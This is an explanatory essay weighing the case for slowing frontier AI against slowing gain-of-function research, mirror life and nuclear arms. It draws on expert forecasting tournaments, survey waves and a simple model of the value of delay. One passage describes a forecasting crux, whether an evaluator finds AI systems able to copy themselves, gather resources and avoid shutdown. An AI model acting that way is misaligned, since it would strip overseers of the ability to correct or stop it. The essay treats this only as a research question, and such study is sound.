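# Comparing the case for slowing AI with the case for slowing other dangerous technologies

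## What is being compared when people propose slowing a technology?

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement said that reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some people who had worked on the older dangers also signed, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

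The statement that people signed for the Center for AI Safety in 2023 does not rank AI against nuclear war. The headline of the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the headline was not part of what people signed. In the same release, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the level of effort that the world had given to nuclear risk. That is a claim about effort, and it could be right or wrong whatever the scale of the danger. Pollsters later reused the signed statement as a survey question, which respondents could agree with whichever of the two risks they feared more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

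Campaigns to slow AI, stop dangerous pathogen research and restrain nuclear arms compete for the same political attention, money and talent, so agreement gets harder when somebody has to choose between them. "Slowing" covers any deliberate measure that makes a technology, or one dangerous part of it, arrive later than it otherwise would. These measures include a lasting ban and a pause of a week or two at one company, which AI developers tried in 2026.

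### Risk, delay and effort

People who disagree about which technology to slow first are often answering different questions. Some are asking which technology carries the largest risk. Others are asking where a year of delay would remove the most risk. A donor or an official with a fixed budget needs to know where the next unit of effort would remove the most risk. The answers can all differ, because a large risk is not necessarily one that delay or extra effort would reduce much.

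Here is an invented example. The letters don't stand for real technologies.

| Technology | Total risk of catastrophe | Risk that a year's delay removes | Chance that $10 million buys the delay | Risk that the $10 million removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1 percentage points | 1% | 10 in a million |
| B | 4% | 0.5 percentage points | 0.1% | 5 in a million |
| C | 1% | 0.05 percentage points | 10% | 50 in a million |

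Technology A is the most dangerous, but nobody knows how to make it safer, so waiting barely helps. Researchers working on B improve their safeguards quickly, so a year's delay would help a lot, but several governments and some very rich companies want B as soon as possible. Only a handful of laboratories work on C, and most of them would happily stop. The donor should therefore fund the effort to slow C, even though A has the largest risk and B gains most from delay.

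The last column is also the least certain, because few people can estimate a political campaign's odds of success to within a factor of 20. If the campaign against B had a 2% chance of success instead of 0.1%, B's figure would be 100 in a million, which is higher than C's.

### What slowing means for AI

Proposals to slow AI mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but they differ a great deal in what they would hold back. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) counted three things as slowing. The first is slower AI progress in general, such as from a fall in funding. The second is a shift of people and money from riskier work to other work. This is related to differential technology development, which means delaying technologies that raise risk while advancing those that lower it. The third is a halt to particular categories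 of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems might mean a permanent halt.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* belongs to the last kind. Its more than 71,000 signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presented this call as building on earlier open letters, including the Center's own 2023 sentence. But a prohibition goes much further than that sentence, which the heads of the companies building these systems signed. A person can want to mitigate extinction risk through research, testing or security without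 wanting anything prohibited.

A developer can also hold off training a more capable system, or train it and hold off releasing it, so two people who both support "slowing AI" can disagree about whether next year's training run should go ahead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that in many cases it is better to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

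### What slowing means for pathogens and mirror life

Proposals in biology are much narrower. They single out particular lines of research and leave the rest of biology alone.

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties. In the disputed cases, the pathogen spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Scientists do this work to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

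The most developed attempt to draw a line around the dangerous part is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. Research on a biological agent falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

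- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it hardier or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making hosts more susceptible;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Research that might develop into prohibited work goes to an independent review body.

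The ban covers only federal funding. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. The ban applies to laboratory work and exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless that research involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

Mirror life is a stranger case because it doesn't exist. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves, and known life uses one form for its proteins and the opposite for its genetic material. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes mirror life as a hypothetical organism, such as a bacterium, with all these molecules reversed. Some scientists fear that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would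 not recognise it.

The proposed limit here would allow work on the parts of a mirror organism but not the creation of the organism itself. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, grants that individual mirror molecules might lead to more stable drugs but finds no practical benefit in a self-replicating mirror organism. The exact stopping point is less settled. A policy brief from the United Nations University reports that chemists have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and it predicts that the risk will grow sharply once replication becomes possible. Some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins), according to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

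Researchers who raised the alarm about mirror life wrote for Think Global Health that they want to ensure it is never created, a stronger aim than slowing it. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that it would pose no severe risk. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which quotes that text, adds that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Both the conference text and the call to prohibit superintelligence require the people who want to build the technology to show that it is safe before they start. But the superintelligence call would restrict pursuit of a goal that many leading AI companies have stated, whereas a ban on mirror organisms would deprive biologists of very little that they want.

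### What slowing means for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so governments can now hold back only the growth of arsenals, the testing of new designs and the spread of weapons to states that have none. "A year of delay" might therefore mean that a state seeking a bomb goes another year without one, or that a government leaves planned warheads unbuilt for a year.

The timing of the danger also differs. A nuclear war could start in any year in which the arsenals exist, so a measure that only blocks new warheads leaves most of the existing risk in place. A complete stop on superintelligence or mirror life keeps the technology's own danger at zero while the stop lasts, but it is unclear how much danger remains when the stop ends. "A year's delay" therefore means rather different things across the three fields, and an advocate who compares them should state which measure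 is being delayed.

### Which catastrophe

The ranking also depends on what counts as a disaster. The main forecasting studies use the threshold of a global catastrophe, an event that kills more than 10% of humanity (today, more than 800 million people) within five years. Another threshold is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kestin and Soares, for instance, asked an audience at Harvard about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording they adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

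Neither category contains the other. If AI systems made every important decision from now on and nobody died, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left survivors who rebuilt would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Which technology looks more dangerous can depend on whether we measure global or existential risk. Suppose one technology has a 6% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of causing an existential one, and the corresponding chances for another are 3% and 2%. The first is twice as likely to cause a global catastrophe, but the second is twenty times as likely to cause an existential one. AI will usually look worse on the existential measure, because the main arguments about its dangers concern extinction or loss of control, while many nuclear scenarios leave survivors.

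How much worse an existential catastrophe is than a global one depends on one's ethical view. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now. On that view, extinction can be at most about ten times as bad as the smallest global catastrophe, since it kills everyone instead of a tenth of the population. The impersonal view also counts people who might exist later, so this limit doesn't apply. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for his analysis of AI timing, but observes that existential risk becomes a central concern on the impersonal view.

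### A formula for the comparison

The value of an effort to slow a technology is its chance of producing delay, multiplied by what the delay would be worth:

*V* = *p* × (*R* + *S* − *B*)

Here *V* is the value of the effort, such as a campaign, treaty negotiation or grant, and *p* is how much the effort raises the chance of a given delay. *R* is the reduction in the technology's own risk if the delay happens. *S* is the change in all other risks, positive if the delay lowers them and negative if it raises them. *B* is the benefits people lose by waiting. Dividing each effort's *V* by its cost lets us compare two efforts.

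The technology's total risk isn't a term in the formula, but it limits *R*, because no delay can remove more risk than there is. How close *R* comes to that limit depends on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI laboratory that temporarily stops making its systems more capable and then resumes the same path. Its existing systems remain somewhat dangerous during the pause, so if safety research achieves nothing in that time, the pause only adds risk. With an exposure of 0.1% a month (a made-up figure), a six-month pause would add about 0.6 percentage points. Another month is worth taking only if the research done in it reduces later risk by more than the month adds.

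The sign of *S* is disputed for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China could make war more likely by encouraging the automation of nuclear decisions and leaving each side unsure of the balance of power. If so, slowing the race would also lower nuclear risk. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence, one whose aims fit human interests, could help governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons, so delaying it would prolong exposure to those dangers. Both could be true, since the first effect would occur before superintelligence and the second after it. Determining the sign of *S* therefore requires estimating which effect is larger.

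If *S* is bad enough, the whole bracket becomes negative. Suppose technology B in the table would cut other risks by 0.6 percentage points a year once it arrived. Delaying it for a year would remove 0.5 points of risk and add 0.6, a net increase of 0.1 points, so a campaign that slowed it more effectively would do more harm.

*B* varies widely between the fields. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts it close to zero for mirror organisms, so even a small *R* would justify stopping them. For gain-of-function research it is contested. CIDRAP reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the federal ban will hamper the country's response to future outbreaks. For superintelligence, Bostrom counts cures for all diseases and the reversal of ageing among the benefits. These benefits are measured in lives and health while *R* and *S* are probabilities, so comparing them requires a way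 to convert one into the other. If only living people count, one percentage point of extinction risk equals roughly 80 million expected deaths, and lost cures can weigh heavily against that. If future people count as well, the same percentage point may outweigh nearly any delay in medicine.

The remaining term, *p*, has the least evidence behind it. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, but admits having little evidence for this. Grace also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as their enemies. That hostility would do harm whether or not a delay followed, so anyone using the formula should subtract it separately, outside the bracket. The following sections examine each term.

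## How large do experts judge each risk to be, and how far can their estimates be trusted?

Slowing a technology can't remove more risk than the technology poses, so the comparison needs estimates of each technology's total risk. No technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity, so researchers can't estimate this risk by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires. They ask people for their judgement instead.

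For some years the best-known estimates were those of the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, a category that includes more than extinction, at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens, 0.1% from nuclear war and about one in six from all causes together. The researcher Hadshar, who tabulates these figures beside later ones, warns that they aren't directly comparable. Ord's estimates are one careful person's judgement from before the recent run of AI progress, and they are now mostly of historical interest.

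### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, existential risk or other relevant subjects.

Participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. The organisers also put them in teams, where they compared, debated and revised their forecasts. Each team wrote a document setting out its main arguments and disagreements. The process had four stages, and the medians for AI and nuclear risk come from the last.

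The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest scored highest. Participants could also win prizes for good written arguments. Reciprocal scoring discourages careless answers, but it directly rewards knowing other people's opinions.

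The organisers kept the question about a pathogen killing a tenth of humanity out of the main tournament because they feared that debating how it might happen would produce dangerous ideas. They asked it in separate surveys at the start and the end, which collected no written reasons. Only seven biological experts answered the closing survey.

The table's medians for AI come from Hadshar, those for nuclear risk from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation), those for biological risk from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and those for total risk from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. "Catastrophe" again means more than 10% of humanity dead within five years. "Extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000 people.

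| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The experts ranked AI as the most likely cause of either outcome. They ranked nuclear weapons second for killing a tenth of humanity and engineered pathogens second for extinction.

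Both groups agree with Ord that AI is the most likely cause of the worst outcome, but they agree on little else. Ord thought engineered pathogens were 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. A campaigner choosing between limits on pathogen research and nuclear arms would get opposite advice from Ord and the superforecasters.

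Comparing risks within the expert columns also requires care, because different experts judged each one. About 30 AI experts judged AI, 13 nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons, and the seven biological experts judged pathogens. Williams writes that every group, including these specialists, considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause either outcome. But the biological experts' median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens was 1%, higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons, which seems to conflict with that claim. With so few respondents, either ranking could be due to who happened to take part.

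The experts' ranking of the two risks also depends on the deadline. Both groups thought nuclear catastrophe was more likely than AI catastrophe by 2030. Superforecasters put the chances at 0.5% for nuclear and 0.01% for AI, and experts put them at 1% and 0.35%. For 2050, experts ranked AI higher, at 5% to 3.4%, but superforecasters did not for any date.

A short calculation shows how differently the forecasters saw the two dangers. If the chance of a catastrophe in one period is *f*, and it stays the same from period to period, the chance of at least one catastrophe over *n* periods is

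*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues show how a small annual risk adds up: a 1% chance of nuclear war each year comes to 63.4% over a century. The superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 0.5% chance by the end of 2030, a little over eight years after the tournament. The period from the tournament to the end of 2100 is about 9.6 times as long, so at a constant rate the risk would grow to 4.7%. They said 4%, so they saw the danger as roughly constant from year to year. Their 0.01% for AI by 2030 would grow to only 0.1% by 2100 at a constant rate, but they said 2.13%, more than twenty times as much. They evidently thought that nearly all of AI's danger lay after 2030.

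### Why the forecasters disagreed

The experts' median estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but more than seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of nuclear war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one at all.

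Forecasters also disagreed about how to use history to estimate the chance of nuclear war. Some started from a base rate of zero, because no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters who gave more weight to Cold War near misses tended to make higher estimates.

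Biological risks have a longer record, but the forecasters largely set it aside. Most teams estimated that outbreaks killing more than 1% of humanity within five years have occurred at a rate of about 0.3% a year, which would imply a 20–24% chance of another by 2100. The median forecast for a natural pathogen on that scale was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among experts. The main argument for estimates so far below the historical rate was that medicine and public health have improved. That is reasonable, but the forecasters had no data showing how much to lower the estimate, so the size of the reduction is a judgement.

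For AI there was no record to start from. Participants argued about whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive in time, whether anything could kill people in the remotest places, and whether anyone would hand critical systems over to AI. The first question turned out to matter a lot. In a closing survey, the organisers asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), in this case cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than in the table because only some participants answered.)

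The organisers also asked how people would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as AI catastrophe. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk more than AI only when they had $50 billion to divide in a world that was spending nothing on the risks. Hadshar's explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

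### The 2026 panel

These forecasts predate most of what people now call modern AI. More recent ones come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys repeatedly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on Wave 9 of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The institute asked panel members to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios, using the same 10% threshold as in the tournament. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert estimates were as follows.

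| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid progress. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk by dividing each respondent's AI estimate by that person's total and taking the median.

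The 10% is close to the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress, but the two figures don't show a trend because they come from different people. The superforecasters also think AI is likely to do serious harm. In Wave 9, their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, above the experts' 62%. The two groups' main disagreement is over the chance of a far worse event, one that kills hundreds of millions of people.

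Some catastrophes fit more than one category. If somebody uses AI to design a pathogen that kills a billion people, the disaster could be counted as either AI or biological. Panel members who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. AI's 67% therefore probably includes some events that a biosecurity or nuclear expert would also count, so adding it to separate estimates for those fields risks counting the same events twice.

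### Why the gap between scenarios is not the effect of slowing AI

The panel estimated the risk if progress is slow and the risk if it is rapid, not the effect of a policy that makes progress slower than it would have been. The eight-point difference between 2% and 10% therefore doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI, and can't be used as *R* in the formula from the previous section.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI is either hard or easy to build, and nobody knows which. If it is hard, progress will be slow whatever governments do, and the risk is 2%. If it is easy, progress will be rapid, and the risk is 10%. Forecasters who understood this perfectly would report a risk eight points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Now suppose that AI is easy to build and governments agree on a treaty that slows it. The treaty might cut the risk to 7% if researchers use the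 time well, or raise it to 11% if the work moves to secret laboratories with worse safeguards. The forecasters' eight-point gap is consistent with either result.

A forecaster's estimate of the risks under slow AI progress also depends on why progress is slow. A treaty, a financial crash or a war over chip factories could each slow it, but a war would raise nuclear risk and a treaty might lower it. The forecaster has to imagine some mixture of these causes.

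The two scenarios also differ by far more than a six-month pause or a year's delay could explain. The difference is most of the distance between a good assistant and a machine that can match the best humans at everything. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2100. AI could progress slowly until 2030 and very fast afterwards, so the 2% already includes some risk from rapid progress later.

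The panel's written reasons are better evidence for slowing than the gap is. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. That is a claim about cause and effect, but they didn't put a number on it. Getting a number would require asking about a specific measure, such as a two-year halt to larger training runs from a given date. Williams made a similar proposal after the tournament, which was to ask for the risk conditional on different policies. The question would still need careful wording, or people would start guessing what kind of world adopts such a policy.

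Readers also cannot average the two scenarios into a single forecast without knowing how likely each one is. An earlier wave of the survey seemed to provide that information. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% figure for the rapid scenario, but it had asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match for reality. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even a perfect reasoner would answer this question differently from a direct question about the scenario's probability. The institute then corrected its wording in November 2025, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. It maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

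### Who answered, and what they thought the question meant

Forecasters in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This suggests that part of each estimate reflects how fragile the forecaster thinks the world is in general, rather than the specific technology.

This is less of a problem when comparing risks. Suppose one forecaster's estimates are all ten times another's. They disagree about the size of every risk but agree on how AI compares with nuclear weapons, because the factor of ten cancels when each forecaster's estimate for AI is divided by their estimate for nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to prefer Wave 9's shares, which the institute calculated separately for each person. The cancellation fails in the tournament's expert columns. If people who choose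 to study AI risk are more pessimistic than people who choose to study nuclear strategy, AI will look more dangerous even if the two risks are equal.

The tournament shows some signs of such selection. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with limited resources and often worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter under the institute's announcement says that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual even among those who signed up. Williams counts eight graduate students among the 14 biological experts who started, and warns against treating the group as representative of the field.

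This makes "experts think" too strong a description of what the tournament measured. It doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since people may join a movement concerned about AI because they have looked at the arguments and found them convincing.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than how participants are recruited. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A researcher at the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, most of whom either had settled views or were used to working with probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could matter, because the tournament's disagreement over AI extinction was only about a factor of eight. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters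 and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the numbers could be too high or too low but were still worth having as a starting point for argument.

Estimates of "catastrophic" risk are also hard to compare because experts may mean different things by the word. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. They surely overlap, but even complete overlap would leave the chance at 10% or more. Wave 9's experts gave only 1% by 2030, even under rapid progress. The two panels may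 have held wildly different views, but more likely they had different events in mind. The MIT figure is therefore not comparable with a nuclear estimate that uses a 10%-of-humanity threshold.

### Why discussion did not bring agreement

Tournament participants who disagreed by a factor of eight barely moved closer after months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no one can be proved wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

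Former participants offered more mundane explanations in the comments under the institute's announcement. They had to argue in written comments, often with anonymous strangers. One remembered waiting a week or more for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Others mentioned hasty notes, people dropping out, and participants' stubborn loyalty to their own teams.

The institute then tried again with fewer people, on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by other people in effective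 altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

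The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. On average, the group expected a top crux to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one.

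The concerned group and the sceptics did disagree about timing. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. If the sceptics are right, there are four centuries to prepare, and one more year would add rather little. The dispute therefore matters for judging the value of delay as well as the size of the risk.

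Some of the gap seems to come from the two groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. It's hard to see which forecasting question could settle this disagreement.

### Does accuracy in the short run say anything about 2100?

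Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. The first feedback came in 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had been resolved. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

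Although the two groups were about equally accurate overall, both made large errors in particular fields. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. In both cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

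These results arguably should change our view of 2100. The superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk depended partly on a belief that advanced AI was far off. In the closing survey, their extinction estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. If events have undermined their belief that advanced AI is far off, their 0.38% is probably too low by their own reasoning. There is also some evidence that forecasting skill can hold up over long periods. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Experts on nuclear proliferation beat well-educated generalists at predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, even at the longest range. When the experts gave a country better than even odds of doing so, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

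In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. People with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, did give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts with each other.

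Nuclear proliferation is easier to forecast than nuclear war. In 1997, the proliferation experts studied by Tetlock and colleagues gave an 11% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. For 100 years ahead, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate didn't narrow the range. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the generalists, with the same knowledge and reasoning. When no war occurs, the lowest forecast scores best, whether or not the danger was real. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) also found extraordinary uncertainty in estimates of nuclear escalation, and traced it mainly to deep disagreement about how escalation works.

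The two answers are compatible if we separate a forecaster's premises from the final estimate. The short-run results are good evidence against the premise that AI would improve slowly, and anyone whose estimate relied on it should revise that estimate. The results provide very little evidence about whether a highly capable AI would then kill people, and most of the remaining disagreement is about that question. Even assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 6%.

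## When does delaying a technology lower total risk?

How much risk a year's delay removes depends partly on the kind of risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Asteroids pose a state risk, since a large impact is more likely over two centuries than over one. Step risk arises once, when people do something new and dangerous, such as launching the first superintelligent AI.

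Existing nuclear arsenals are a state risk, because a war could start in any year until the weapons are gone. Governments can lower this risk by making war less likely each year or by eliminating the weapons sooner. Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per century that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. At that rate, a year without warheads would remove about 0.001 percentage points of existential risk. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, which implies that the same year would remove about 0.05 percentage points of global catastrophic risk.

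The world would get that benefit even if everybody wasted the year. But delaying a step lowers its risk only if somebody uses the time to make it safer.

### A rule for timing

Suppose that AI launched at time *T* would cause an existential catastrophe with probability *r*(*T*). Until then, the world faces a background hazard rate *h* from everything else. Suppose also that a safe launch ends the background risk, because a superintelligence with good aims could prevent wars and stop pandemics. Humanity's chance of survival is then

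survival = e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *r*(*T*))

Here e^(−*hT*) is the chance of lasting until the launch, and 1 − *r*(*T*) is the chance that the launch goes well. Differentiating with respect to *T* shows that waiting improves the odds as long as

yearly fall in *r* > *h* × (1 − *r*)

The left side is how much a year of safety work reduces the risk from AI. The right side is the background risk added by waiting another year, multiplied by 1 − *r* because a pandemic that kills everyone during the wait makes no difference in futures where AI would have killed them anyway. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a version of this condition and credits it to Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026).

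Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics (1 in 30) and nuclear war (1 in 1,000) add up to about 3.4% a century, or 0.034% a year. With *r* at 10%, the right side is 0.034% × 0.9, or about 0.03 percentage points. A year's delay therefore lowers total risk if it cuts the risk from AI from 10% to below 9.97%.

That threshold is very low. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a year of alignment research (work on giving AI the aims its developers intend) would remove about one percentage point of risk, more than thirty times the threshold. McAleese assumed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers working at a steady pace would need about 50 years to solve the alignment problem. McAleese called these numbers very uncertain but argued that getting the order of magnitude right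 was enough. That is reasonable given the thirtyfold margin, though the guess isn't based on any measurement.

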